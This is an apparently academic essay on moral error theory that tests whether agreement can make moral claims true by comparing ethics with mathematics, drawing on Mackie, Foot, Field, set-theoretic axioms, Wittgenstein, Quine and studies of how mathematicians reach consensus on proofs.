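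The evidence is mixed on whether Mackie, who coined the term "error theory", was an error theorist in the modern sense. He called his view moral scepticism, and he asked whether it made all affirmative moral judgements false but gave no direct answer. Lossau, in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, thinks that his argument didn't require him to take a position. If Berker is right, Mackie was not an error theorist in the modern sense. He could accept that moral claims are true relative to a society's standards, and would deny only that those standards have any authority beyond what people give them.

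Modern error theorists can reply that "wrong" doesn't mean "forbidden by the standards we share". An abolitionist can say "slavery is wrong, though our standards permit it" without contradicting himself, but a grader who says "this apple is top grade, though our standards put it in the second grade" contradicts himself. Redefining "wrong" to make moral claims true is like redefining "witch" as "person whom the village calls a witch" to make it true that witches exist.

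The abolitionist's sentence is good evidence about how some people use the word "wrong", but it doesn't show that everyone uses it that way. In Pölzler and Wright's survey, many participants thought that moral truth depends partly on the dominant beliefs in their culture. If those people mean what the defender says they mean, error theory can be true only of other people's moral claims.

### Morality and etiquette

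Even if the defender is right about the meaning of "wrong", it is unclear why someone who rejects the shared standards should follow them. Philippa Foot raised this problem by comparing morality with etiquette in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971) and in a better-known paper a year later.

Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given what they want, from categorical imperatives, which apply whatever they want. If we tell a traveller that she should take the noon train and then learn that she doesn't want to go anywhere, we have to take the advice back. But we don't take back "you should not steal" when we learn that a thief has no interest in honesty. Many philosophers concluded that moral requirements are categorical and therefore give everyone reasons to act.

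Foot noticed that rules of etiquette and club rules work in the same way. In her etiquette example, someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense. In her club example, the secretary tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room, but the member is resigning tomorrow and would be delighted to cause a scandal. The secretary doesn't have to withdraw the remark, even though the member may have no reason to obey.

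Anyone who thinks moral rules are different from rules of etiquette faces a dilemma. If a rule gives people reasons merely because it applies to them regardless of what they want, then anyone can create reasons by making up silly rules with "should" in them. If it doesn't, we need a further explanation of why moral rules give reasons to someone who doesn't care about morality. Foot thought philosophers had only ever insisted that moral rules do this, and that a devotee of etiquette could insist on the same about etiquette.

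Breaking a rule of etiquette usually does little harm, while breaking a moral rule can ruin someone's life. This difference explains why most people care more about morality. But it gives a person who is indifferent to other people's suffering a reason to follow moral rules only if suffering gives everyone a reason, which is the claim in dispute.

The comparison is also awkward for error theorists. Foot didn't conclude that moral claims are untrue. In her 1972 paper, as quoted in Hauptli's course notes (2013), she wrote that moral judgements have "no better claim to be categorical imperatives" than statements about etiquette. From the moral point of view, an amoral man really should not steal, just as from the point of view of etiquette he should answer the invitation in the third person. If that is all people mean by "should", Mackie's first step fails. Foot thought that any sense of something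 more might reflect how strictly people teach morality, much as someone can feel that they are falling without believing it.

So if Foot was right, the consensus argument could survive error theory, but its moral truths would have no more authority than table manners. A community can't solve this problem by agreeing on an extra rule that everyone has reason to obey the other rules. If an etiquette book included such a rule, a reader who didn't care about etiquette would have no more reason to follow it than to follow the rest of the book.

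Communities can give dissenters other reasons to comply by punishing people who break the rules, and people who benefit from cooperation usually have reason to protect their reputation. But these reasons no longer apply when a person is powerful or can avoid being caught. They also depend on the consequences of breaking the rule, so they would apply equally to a bad rule with the same penalty.

Foot found this less alarming than many of her readers did. She wrote that people can care about justice or the relief of suffering for their own sake, and that the citizens of Leningrad held out through the siege without worrying that their defence depended on one another's loyalty. This is a good reply to the fear that morality would collapse, but it gives victims no argument to use against people who don't care about these things. Foot later abandoned the view.

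### Does any question remain once the standard is fixed?

In a 2025 online debate about moral realism, one participant argued that moral questions make sense once somebody specifies a standard. On this view, "Is this wrong according to utilitarianism?" has a definite answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but "Is it wrong, full stop?" has no definite answer. Another participant replied that fully specifying the standard turns every moral question into a question of logic. If the standard consists of three principles, asking whether it requires something means asking whether that follows from them. In the second participant's view, though, people mostly want to know which principles to accept.

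The first participant answered that many hard questions remain. For example, it is hard to know whether one's own values would be satisfied by a life spent in a machine that supplied any experience one liked. People can also compare standards by asking which is more consistent or fits their considered judgements better. The other participant said that people disagree about which standards are really warranted, and the first asked what would warrant them.

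The first participant was right that applying a standard can be hard. But a slaveholder and an abolitionist could agree about everything each of their standards implies and still disagree about which standard is warranted. A defender of the consensus argument might say that the warranted standard is the one most people share. That answer uses agreement as a further standard, and the minority can ask why agreement should count. Realists and error theorists both think this is a real question. Realists think it has an answer that doesn't depend on agreement, while error theorists think no standard is warranted in the sense the question requires.

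The realist participant also argued that standards for belief raise the same problem. Something is "grue" if it is green and first seen before 2030, or blue and not first seen before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but it is surely more reasonable to expect emeralds found in 2031 to be green. Wanting accurate beliefs doesn't explain why, because someone who expects those emeralds to be grue, and therefore blue, wants accurate beliefs too. If some expectations are more reasonable than others whatever anyone's standards are, then binding requirements exist after all, and moral ones look less strange.

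The other participant accepted that "reasonable" is also relative to a goal, and feels absolute because so many people share that goal. An error theorist can say the same, but must then admit that the arguments for error theory give someone who rejects our standards of evidence no reason to believe it. That is uncomfortable, but it doesn't make the theory inconsistent, because the arguments could still be good by the standards nearly everyone uses.

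### Is "2 + 2 = 4" true?

The consensus argument relies on the claim that agreed axioms are enough for truth in mathematics. Hartry Field denied that mathematics contains many truths of the ordinary kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes views like his as error theories about mathematics.

Taken at face value, "2 is an even number" describes an object, the number 2. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes requires infinitely many such objects. Numbers are supposed to have no location in space or time and no effect on anything, so it is hard to see how people could know about them. Field saw no good reason to believe they exist and concluded that sentences that require them are false. For him, "2 + 2 = 4" is true only according to standard mathematics, much as "Oliver Twist lived in London" is true only according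 to Dickens's novel.

Many philosophers think that scientists' constant and successful use of numbers is a good reason to believe that numbers exist. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Field tried to show that science could do without them. He rewrote Newton's theory of gravity so that it referred to points and regions of space and time but not to numbers, and argued that mathematics only provides a shortcut to conclusions that already follow from the physical facts. For example, if a bowl contains an apple, a different apple and no other apples, and likewise two pears, then logic alone shows that it contains a fruit, a second, a third and a fourth. Adding 2 and 2 is faster, but the result would be right even if numbers didn't exist. Critics doubt that Field's method could work for all of modern physics.

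If Field is right, an error theorist can fully accept the comparison between ethics and mathematics. On this view, "Slavery is wrong" is true according to our shared morality and "2 + 2 = 4" is true according to standard mathematics, but neither is simply true. Mathematicians' choice of axioms settles what the mathematical story contains but doesn't bring numbers into existence. An error theorist who accepts this view rejects the first premise of the consensus argument and need not reject the third.

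Field's view is controversial, and one can hold that mathematics is true without believing in numbers. Geoffrey Hellman interprets a mathematical statement as saying, roughly, that the axioms are consistent and that the statement follows from them. On that interpretation, "2 + 2 = 4" is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that whether to include "according to standard mathematics" in the meaning of a sentence may be a matter of taste.

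The same choice matters more in ethics. Mathematicians can do nearly all their work by asking what follows from their axioms, so adding "according to standard mathematics" to a theorem changes little for them. But an anthropologist who supports slavery can agree with an abolitionist that slavery is wrong according to the abolitionist's morality. If the abolitionist meant only that by calling slavery wrong, the two would not disagree about the claim.

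### What agreement can do if error theory is right

Even if no moral claim is true, people still need to keep promises and restrain violence. Mackie thought the main function of morality was to make up for people's limited sympathy for one another, and agreed rules can do this whether or not they are true. A few error theorists recommend giving up moral language, while others think it is too useful to lose.

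Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), recommended treating morality as a useful fiction. He compared it with a resolution to do fifty sit-ups a day. Nothing important depends on the number fifty, but a person who allows exceptions will probably stop exercising, so it helps to think "I must do fifty" without quite believing it. In the same way, thinking "stealing is wrong" may help someone resist a temptation they would regret giving in to.

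Joyce's proposal requires agreement, because people who make believe together have to use the same story. Their agreement would determine what the story contained, as a novelist determines where a character lives. But a slave society could agree on a story in which slavery is permissible, and an error theorist couldn't call that story any less true than ours. The error theorist would have to object instead that it serves the slaves' interests badly. It is also doubtful whether a story people know to be fiction could restrain them when the stakes are high. Ridge cites Mackie's remark that nobody could consistently attach much importance to praising a god they recognised as existing only in believers' minds.

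Jonas Olson proposed in 2014 that error theorists should keep their moral beliefs. They can believe error theory in the seminar room and believe that stealing is wrong when they are out shopping. People do sometimes hold conflicting beliefs in this way. A nervous passenger may know that flying is safe and still be convinced during take-off that the plane will crash. Agreement would help to keep moral beliefs in place, since people tend to think a moral claim is objective when they believe that others share it. Ridge finds this an unhealthy way to think. It also seems likely to fail when people most need guidance, because a hard moral decision makes them reflect, and reflection brings error theory to mind.

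The remaining proposal is to change what moral words mean, so that "wrong" comes to mean something like "forbidden by the rules we have agreed on". One objection to such reforms is that they change the subject. Ridge, developing Moberger's interpretation, thinks that Mackie had a less drastic reform in mind, which Ridge calls "conceptual pruning". For example, some gamblers think that luck is a quality that makes a person likely to win the next hand, and nobody has that quality. But "lucky" can also mean only that someone did better than anyone could reasonably have expected, which is true of many people. We can drop the first use and keep the second. Similarly, if people sometimes use "wrong" just to speak from within a shared set of rules, they could keep that use and stop applying the word to requirements that nobody made.

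On this reading of Mackie, agreement would matter a great deal. He wrote that morality is "not to be discovered but to be made", and that people may have to remake parts of it. He thought promise-keeping was worth preserving, for example, but that patriotism might have outlived its usefulness. The reasons for remaking morality would come from what people want and care about, so groups with different concerns could have good reason to make different moralities.

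After such a reform, "slavery is wrong" would be true when we said it, which is what the consensus argument was meant to establish. But it would be true partly because we had decided to use "wrong" that way, and an error theorist could accept it, giving up only the word's old meaning. A slave society could carry out the same reform, and "slavery is not wrong" would then be true when said there. Abolitionists there would need another word for what they had been trying to say.

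## What mathematicians agree on, and what their agreement does

The first premise of the consensus argument is that mathematicians' agreement on axioms and rules determines what is true in mathematics. Mathematicians agree to an unusual degree, but what they agree on is harder to state than it seems.

Mathematicians establish a result by proving it. Euclid, for example, proved that there are infinitely many primes, the whole numbers above 1 that have no divisors except 1 and themselves. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, you get a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. The primes that divide this number exactly are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

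The proof relies on familiar facts about multiplication and division, which follow from a few axioms about whole numbers that Giuseppe Peano published in 1889. One is that every number has a next number. Another, the principle of induction, is that if 0 has a property, and the next number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. Mathematicians seldom write formal proofs, because most would be too long to read. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, describes an ordinary proof as an argument that convinces experts that a formal proof exists.

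Experts normally have in mind the axioms of ZFC (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). A set is a collection that mathematicians treat as a single object, and they can translate almost every mathematical statement into one about sets. Gottlob Frege had assumed that every condition picks out a set. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Ernst Zermelo's axioms of 1908 avoid the contradiction by allowing only certain ways of forming sets. *Axiomatic Set Theory Independence and New Axioms* (2025), a lecture slide deck, dates the full system to a paper Zermelo published in 1930.

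Most mathematicians agree on ZFC only in the sense that they would let logicians settle a dispute by asking what ZFC implies. Very few could state the relevant axioms, as De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023) acknowledge in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*.

For some axioms, agreement is enough. A group is a collection with an operation that obeys certain rules. For example, the rotations of a cube form a group, where the operation is doing one rotation after another. The axiom that the order in which two elements are combined makes no difference is true of some groups and false of others, and there is nothing further to argue about. Clarke-Doane contrasts this with the axioms of arithmetic, where there seems to be a real question of whether they are true. Many realists would say the same of the axioms of set theory.

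### Three candidates

Clarke-Doane, in *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, distinguishes three claims that mathematicians might have in common when they accept Euclid's theorem:

1. There are infinitely many prime numbers.
2. Euclid's theorem follows from Peano's axioms.
3. Euclid's theorem follows from Peano's axioms if we reason in classical logic.

Mathematicians say that there are infinitely many primes. Taken literally, this implies that infinitely many objects exist. Field denied that they do, though he found no fault in Euclid's reasoning. Clarke-Doane asks whether mathematicians know something about the number of objects in the world that physicists don't. When mathematicians call a theorem true, they may mean only that its proof is correct by the usual standards.

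The theorem can follow from the axioms even if numbers don't exist, but to claim that it follows, we need a view about which logic is correct. In classical logic, every statement is either true or false. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, don't assume this. For example, a classical mathematician can prove that there are irrational numbers a and b such that a to the power b is rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is also an example. An intuitionist will object that this argument doesn't tell us which example works. Intuitionists accept Euclid's theorem, because his proof shows how to find the new prime, but they and classical mathematicians don't always agree about what follows from a set of axioms. Clarke-Doane doubts that typical mathematicians have taken a position on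 which logic is correct.

Only the claim about what follows in classical logic looks widely shared. An intuitionist can confirm that the argument about √2 is classically valid, just as someone who dislikes the rules of bridge can confirm that a bid was legal. Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician who distrusted the principle of induction, announced in 2011 that he had derived a contradiction from Peano's axioms. Other mathematicians showed him a mistake, and, as the website Cognition and Culture recounts, he agreed and withdrew the claim. Nelson's opinion of the axioms differed sharply from his colleagues', yet he and they agreed that his argument broke the rules.

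Clarke-Doane has doubts even here, because people need a logic to work out what follows in a logic. Some mathematicians doubt that numbers as large as 2 to the power 100 exist, so they could deny that any formal proof has that many lines. The philosopher Graham Priest accepts that some contradictions are true, and Clarke-Doane argues that someone who used Priest's arithmetic to study proofs could both affirm and deny that a certain sentence is provable. Hardly anyone holds such views, but proofs can't explain why, since a proof persuades only people who already agree about how to check it. The worry is weaker for short proofs, where checking a line takes little more than comparing its shape with a rule.

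Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023), in *Intuition and Observation*, describe the result as agreement in practice without agreement in theory. Chess players agree in the same way. They all know which moves are legal, but they don't share a theory about the world that makes those moves correct.

### How axioms win acceptance

Russell illustrated the axiom of choice with boots and socks. If you have infinitely many pairs of boots, you can form a set containing one boot from each pair by taking all the left boots. No such rule is available for infinitely many pairs of identical socks, but the axiom implies that a suitable set exists anyway. According to the axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set that contains exactly one member of each.

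Zermelo used this principle in 1904 to prove that every set has a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every non-empty part has a first member. The usual order of the whole numbers from 0 upwards is a well-ordering, but the usual order of the real numbers, which include all fractions and decimals, is not, because there is no smallest positive real number. In 1883 Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, had called it a "law of thought" that every set can be well-ordered, as Granville (2023) notes in *Accepted proofs*. Zermelo's proof showed that this law depended on an assumption that people could question.

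Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue questioned Zermelo's axiom of choice in letters published in 1905. They objected that Zermelo had given no way of defining the set he claimed to have, and nobody could say what a well-ordering of the real numbers would look like. Jacques Hadamard replied that a thing can exist even if no one can describe it. Zermelo pointed out in 1908 that mathematicians had been using the axiom without noticing. Lebesgue's own theory of measure, which extends the ideas of length and area, needs a weak form of it.

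The axiom then proved useful in one field after another. Algebraists needed it to prove that every vector space has a basis, a set of directions that can be combined to reach every point. It also had surprising consequences. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together again as two balls of the original size. The pieces are too irregular to have a volume, so the theorem doesn't contradict anything about real objects, but some mathematicians thought it counted against the axiom. Kurt Gödel removed a different worry in 1938 by showing that if the other axioms of set theory are consistent, adding choice can't produce a contradiction. Most mathematicians now use the axiom freely, though some still point out where they need it.

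Russell gave a general account of this kind of acceptance in 1907. He thought that people often believe axioms because they can see that the consequences are true, rather than the other way round. Nobody came to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 by deriving it from set theory, and if a set theory implied that 2 + 2 = 5, mathematicians would reject the theory. Russell compared this method with the way scientists support general laws, and Gödel later agreed.

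Under the axiom of replacement, for example, if a rule assigns exactly one thing to each member of a set, the things assigned also form a set. Zermelo left this axiom out in 1908, and Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem noticed in 1922 that his axioms were too weak without it. Clarke-Doane points out that set theorists need replacement to prove that the number ω + ω exists, which is the position someone would reach after counting through all the whole numbers and then through as many again. Mathematicians also need it for a theorem about infinite games that Donald Martin proved in 1975.

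Replacement also implies that some extraordinarily large sets exist. Set theorists number the infinite sizes aleph-0, aleph-1 and so on. One sequence of these sizes starts with aleph-0, moves to the aleph whose number is aleph-0, then to the aleph whose number is that one, and continues without end. The philosopher George Boolos thought that the first number beyond all of these "probably doesn't exist". He had earlier written that replacement was adopted because it has many desirable consequences and apparently no undesirable ones. His doubt shows that an argument from an axiom's consequences can fail to convince someone who finds one of them hard to believe.

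Ash and Clarke-Doane think that Russell's comparison with science fails here. Physicists who believe in dark matter and physicists who would rather change the law of gravity agree about what the telescopes have recorded. Specialists in the foundations of mathematics have no similar set of agreed data. Hermann Weyl rejected a standard axiom about the real numbers, and Doron Zeilberger denies that every whole number has a next one. Ash and Clarke-Doane conclude that no mathematical claim is safe from serious dispute, but this is too strong. Nelson and Zeilberger do small sums like everyone else, and the philosophers who deny that "4 is even" is true do so because they think there are no numbers. The contrast with physics is much stronger in set theory, where experts report opposite intuitions and have no instrument to check them against.

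The wide acceptance of the axioms outside this small group is weaker evidence than it seems. Martin thought individual mathematicians probably often accept an axiom just because they know it is standard. Paul Cohen suspected that training and surroundings greatly influence what people think about foundations.

### A question the axioms leave open

Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, even though there are infinitely many of both. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set has a size between the two. Cantor believed it but couldn't prove it, and David Hilbert put it first on his 1900 list of unsolved problems.

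In 1938 Gödel showed that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't disprove the continuum hypothesis. He described a universe of sets, L, which contains only sets definable in terms of sets from earlier stages, and showed that ZFC and the hypothesis both hold there. In 1963 Cohen showed that ZFC can't prove the hypothesis either. He invented a method called forcing, which extends a universe of sets by adding new ones, and used it to add so many real numbers that the hypothesis failed. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent. Mathematicians accept them and agree that it is pointless to try to settle the hypothesis from the standard axioms.

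If a mathematical statement is true only when it follows from agreed axioms, the continuum hypothesis is neither true nor false. Solomon Feferman (1999) reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?*, where he argued that the hypothesis is too vague to be definitely true or false. Gödel thought it was probably false and that mathematicians should look for new axioms that would disprove it.

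One candidate is the axiom that L contains every set, written V = L. It implies the continuum hypothesis and settles nearly every other question that ZFC leaves open. But many set theorists reject it, partly because it rules out some very large infinite numbers they want to study. Ronald Jensen, a leading expert on L, found the axiom attractive and asked why believing in sets should oblige people to keep positing larger ones. A rival axiom, Martin's Maximum, implies that the hypothesis is false. W. Hugh Woodin argued around 2001 that the hypothesis was false, but later developed a programme that would make it true. Joel David Hamkins defends pluralism, the view that rival theories in a subject are each true of something. He thinks there are many universes of sets, and that the hypothesis holds in some and fails in others.

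Jensen noticed that mathematicians from other fields gave quick and very certain opinions on these alternatives, but disagreed with one another. Set theorists usually offer reasons. Penelope Maddy's *Believing the Axioms* (1988) examined two kinds. Intrinsic reasons come from the concept of a set or from an axiom's intuitive appeal, as when someone says that two sets with the same members are obviously the same set. Extrinsic reasons come from an axiom's consequences, such as the theorems it makes provable. Maddy later gave an extrinsic reason against V = L, arguing that set theory should provide as many kinds of mathematical structure as possible and that this axiom restricts them.

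The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons might help to separate axioms that people have seen to be true from axioms they have adopted because they are useful. But Arana (2024), in *Disagreement About New Axioms in Mathematics*, argues that it is not well defined, and Barton, Ternullo and Venturi (2019), in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, also find it too imprecise. The axiom of choice shows why someone might think so. It implies that, of any two sets, either one is larger or they are the same size. This looks like an extrinsic reason to accept the axiom, because it is a consequence. But a person may like the consequence because comparing sizes seems to be part of what sets are for, which sounds like an intrinsic reason. Mathematicians have also worked with ZFC for a century, so their concept of a set may owe a good deal to the axioms they found useful.

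### Does agreement make theorems true?

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found that Kempe had overlooked some arrangements of countries. Mathematicians say that Kempe's argument was never a proof, though it would have been one until 1890 if acceptance turned arguments into proofs. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem itself in 1976, using a computer.

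A defender of the consensus argument can answer that Kempe broke rules that everybody accepted. On this view, agreement on axioms and rules, rather than on particular results, determines mathematical truth. This is more plausible, and it again makes mathematics resemble chess. Knights move as they do because players agreed on the rules, but players did not decide that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king. They had to discover it, and voting against it would not make it false. Similarly, agreement may explain why mathematicians work with ZFC, but not why a theorem follows from it.

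Agreed axioms can also contradict one another, as Frege's did. Gödel proved in 1931 that if Peano's axioms are consistent, no one can prove their consistency from those axioms alone. Nearly all mathematicians believe they are consistent. But a formal proof of "0 = 1" from the axioms either exists or does not, whatever mathematicians believe. It is much harder to believe that the question of their consistency has no answer than that the continuum hypothesis is neither true nor false.

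Mathematicians came to accept the axiom of choice gradually, over several decades. If their agreement made it true, then the claim that the real numbers have a well-ordering became true at some point in the first half of the twentieth century. Clarke-Doane raises a further difficulty about the mathematics in physics. The Schrödinger equation, for example, describes a physical system's changes by describing a vector. If facts about vectors depend on people, it is hard to see how the equation could state a fact about the world that doesn't depend on people.

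All this assumes that once people have adopted some rules, what follows from them is settled. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned that assumption in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a pupil who has learned to count up in twos but, after 1000, writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too. Arithmetic survives as a shared practice because nearly everyone who has had the same training continues in the same way, without needing a further rule for how to interpret the first.

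Wittgenstein rejects the suggestion that human agreement decides what is true. He thinks that people agree in the language they use, which is different from sharing an opinion. He compares this to measurement. If different people's rulers gave wildly different results for the same table, nobody could measure anything. So measuring depends on people mostly getting the same results, but a table isn't two metres long because people agree that it is. On this reading, people must agree for there to be any arithmetic to get right or wrong, which is a weaker claim than the consensus argument requires. Ernest (2026), in *Questions for a Social Practice Philosophy of Mathematics Based on Later Wittgenstein*, extends Wittgenstein's remarks into a social account of mathematics and asks whether such an account can explain the certainty and objectivity of mathematics.

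Michael Dummett read Wittgenstein more radically in 1959, as holding that people make a fresh decision whenever they accept a step in a proof. On that reading, theorems as well as axioms would depend on agreement. But then Kempe's readers would not have overlooked anything, since only their own decision could have made his steps wrong.

Conventionalists such as Ayer argued in the 1930s that mathematical and logical truths merely reflect decisions about how to use words. "All bachelors are unmarried" is true because of how English speakers use "bachelor", and conventionalists thought "2 + 2 = 4" was true for the same kind of reason. If they were right, speakers' shared decisions about words would make mathematical claims true.

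W. V. Quine replied in "Truth by Convention" (1936) by developing a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. There are infinitely many logical truths, so nobody can adopt them one at a time. People would need general conventions, such as the convention that "q" is true whenever "p" and "if p then q" are both true. Suppose that "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the road is wet" are both true. To conclude that "the road is wet" is true, we have to recognize that the convention covers this case and infer that what holds in every such case holds in this one. If the validity of that inference also comes from a convention, we need another inference to apply that convention, and so on without end. Some logic must therefore be in place before any convention can be applied.

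Conventionalists can say that people follow rules of inference before anyone writes them down, as children follow the grammar of their language, so no one has to infer anything from a stated convention. Quine considered this reply and worried that calling such behaviour a convention explains nothing. Jared Warren defended a version of the reply in *Shadows of Syntax* (2020), and it seems to stop the regress. But on this view rules of language make theorems true, and one person could follow such rules alone. Agreement with other people would matter only because it gave everyone the same language.

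### How mathematicians come to agree on a proof

If agreement doesn't make proofs valid, there must be another reason why mathematicians so often agree about them. De Toffoli and Fontanari point to a norm, described by Kenny Easwaran, that authors should include enough detail for readers to trace the mistake to a particular step if someone finds a counterexample to a theorem. Heawood traced the mistake in Kempe's argument this way, and nobody objected. When proofs don't meet this norm, disputes can last. Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi argued from 1921 to 1949 about a series of attempted proofs of one theorem in algebraic geometry. Both believed the theorem, which Henri Poincaré had already proved by other methods, but their school's standards left too much to intuition for them to settle whose argument worked.

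In *Mathematical consensus*, Wagner (2022) argues that such strong agreement is fairly recent. Earlier European mathematicians, and mathematicians in other cultures, agreed much less about whether arguments were valid, or thought of agreement differently. Agreement rose sharply around 1900, when logicians were developing formal languages for mathematics. Wagner notes that mathematicians hardly ever write formal proofs, so an explanation of the rise has to show how formal methods affect ordinary proofs. If he is right about the history, mathematicians can't agree solely because of their subject matter, which was much the same before 1900.

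Wagner also describes how mathematicians negotiate over doubtful proofs. A critic points to a gap, the author or someone else fills it, and usually everyone accepts the repaired argument, though they may disagree about whether it is the same proof. In 1996 Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono published a proof of Vladimir Arnold's conjecture about how many points certain motions must leave where they started. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017), Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim began publishing papers in 2012 that raised problems in the field, including some in McDuff's own earlier work. They later published a revised proof. Wagner reports in *This proof which is not one* (2025) that Fukaya saw only minor technical differences from the original, while others thought the additions too substantial to dismiss. So mathematicians could agree that the conjecture was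 true and the new proof valid, and still disagree about whether anyone had proved it in 1996.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether some kinds of argument count as proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. They agreed strongly about the ordinary arguments, but not about one that relied on a picture or one that relied on a computer. They knew that many colleagues might not share their judgements on these two.

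Before a proof appears in a journal, another mathematician normally checks it. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers about this process. Referees seldom read a paper line by line. They look hard at the places where the argument is most likely to fail, and they take the author's record into account. The problems they find are usually passages they can't follow, and they and the author may disagree about whether such a passage contains a real gap. The editors didn't think publication guaranteed correctness, and they had more confidence in results that other mathematicians had used for years without trouble.

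Dreher and Heinze (2018) describe a survey in which 40 German mathematicians said they frequently accept a theorem if its proof was published long ago and no contradiction has turned up. This is sensible, because errors in heavily used results tend to cause trouble eventually, but some survive for decades. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. The work exposed mostly minor errors, but Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the 1986 proof of one key component relied on a false assertion, so mathematicians had accepted an invalid proof of a true theorem for forty years.

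## Whether the comparison with mathematics supports consensus in ethics

When someone finds a gap in a proof, mathematicians usually end up agreeing on whether anyone has filled it. Kantians and utilitarians have argued for more than two hundred years about what makes acts right, and they are no closer to agreeing. In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement in Nietzsche*, Leiter (2009) draws on Nietzsche to argue that this lasting disagreement is evidence against moral facts.

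Leiter argues from the lasting disagreement between schools of moral philosophy, not from exotic customs or hard cases such as abortion. Moral philosophers often share a culture and condemn the same acts, yet lifelong Kantians don't become utilitarians, and members of each school increasingly talk only to each other. A realist has to suppose that moral facts exist and that many rational, well-informed philosophers have missed them for two thousand years. Leiter thinks it simpler to suppose that there are no such facts and that philosophers accept whichever premises suit their psychological needs. Leiter thinks this argument doesn't apply to mathematics, because mathematicians across the world agree on many truths.

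If Leiter is right, the consensus argument fails for philosophers because they have no agreed moral axioms. Justin Clarke-Doane has defended ethics in reply, but he does so by arguing that mathematicians don't agree about their axioms either.

### What a proof proves

The philosopher James Rachels wrote in 1998 that mathematics has proofs and that nothing similar gives us access to moral facts. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, answers that a proof shows only that a theorem is true if the axioms are. People can prove moral theorems in that sense too. For example, one axiom might be that we must always do whatever leaves the most people alive. If killing one person would save five others, and nothing else would save any of them, it follows that we must kill that person. The reasoning is as valid as Euclid's, but it won't convince anyone who rejects the axiom.

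In the Columbia News interview *Philosophy Professor Untangles Thorny Matters in His New Book*, Clarke-Doane says that questions about what follows from what have one answer once we have chosen a logic. Whether utilitarianism is true is a different question, which he compares to asking whether the axiom of choice is true.

Mathematical axioms are often less obvious than the theorems they imply, as Russell noticed, so Rachels could not easily separate mathematics from ethics by saying that only mathematical axioms are self-evident. Clarke-Doane thinks that mathematicians justify their axioms by much the same method as moral philosophers, who call it reflective equilibrium. Both groups start with particular claims that seem right, look for principles that would explain them, and revise whichever seems weaker when the two conflict. For example, someone who thinks we must keep every promise,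 but also that a parent may miss a lunch date to take a child to hospital, has to give up one of these beliefs.

Clarke-Doane challenges the suggestion that the particular claims mathematicians start from are self-evident, since some people understand these claims perfectly well and reject them. These people include error theorists about mathematics, such as Field, but also mathematicians such as Weyl and Nelson, who believe in some mathematical truths and deny standard ones. Only error theorists seem to deny that 1 + 1 = 2, just as only moral error theorists seem to deny that burning babies for fun is wrong. But neither claim settles much, since Nelson could accept that 1 + 1 = 2 and still reject the principle of induction, and Kantians and utilitarians can all condemn burning babies despite their disagreements.

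### Whose disagreement counts

A weaker suggestion is that people generally agree on basic mathematical claims, even if a few experts dissent. Clarke-Doane distinguishes two ways disagreement can be widespread. It is widespread over propositions if, for many kinds of claim in a subject, at least two people disagree. It is widespread over people if many pairs of people disagree about something in the subject. Mathematicians disagree about claims in set theory, the theory behind calculus and even arithmetic, so their disagreement is widespread over propositions. But few people take part in these disputes, whereas nearly everyone disagrees with somebody about morality.

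Clarke-Doane thinks that when measuring disagreement about a claim, we should count only people who have a view on it. Suppose that out of 1,000 mathematicians, 30 think some axiom is true, 20 think it is false and 950 have no opinion. Only about 0.1 per cent of all pairs of mathematicians disagree about it, but among the 50 with an opinion, 49 per cent of pairs do. If the axiom were self-evident, the people who had thought about it should agree, and the 950 with no opinion are not evidence about whether it is self-evident.

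Clarke-Doane says that very few mathematicians have a serious view about which axioms are true, and that those who do are notoriously divided. John Bell and Geoffrey Hellman compared the disputes among them to "religious, schismatic controversy". These disputes may even be more troubling than moral ones, since people's interests and religion can explain much moral disagreement but probably explain little disagreement about sets. Clarke-Doane gives examples instead of a count, though, so it is hard to tell how evenly the experts are divided.

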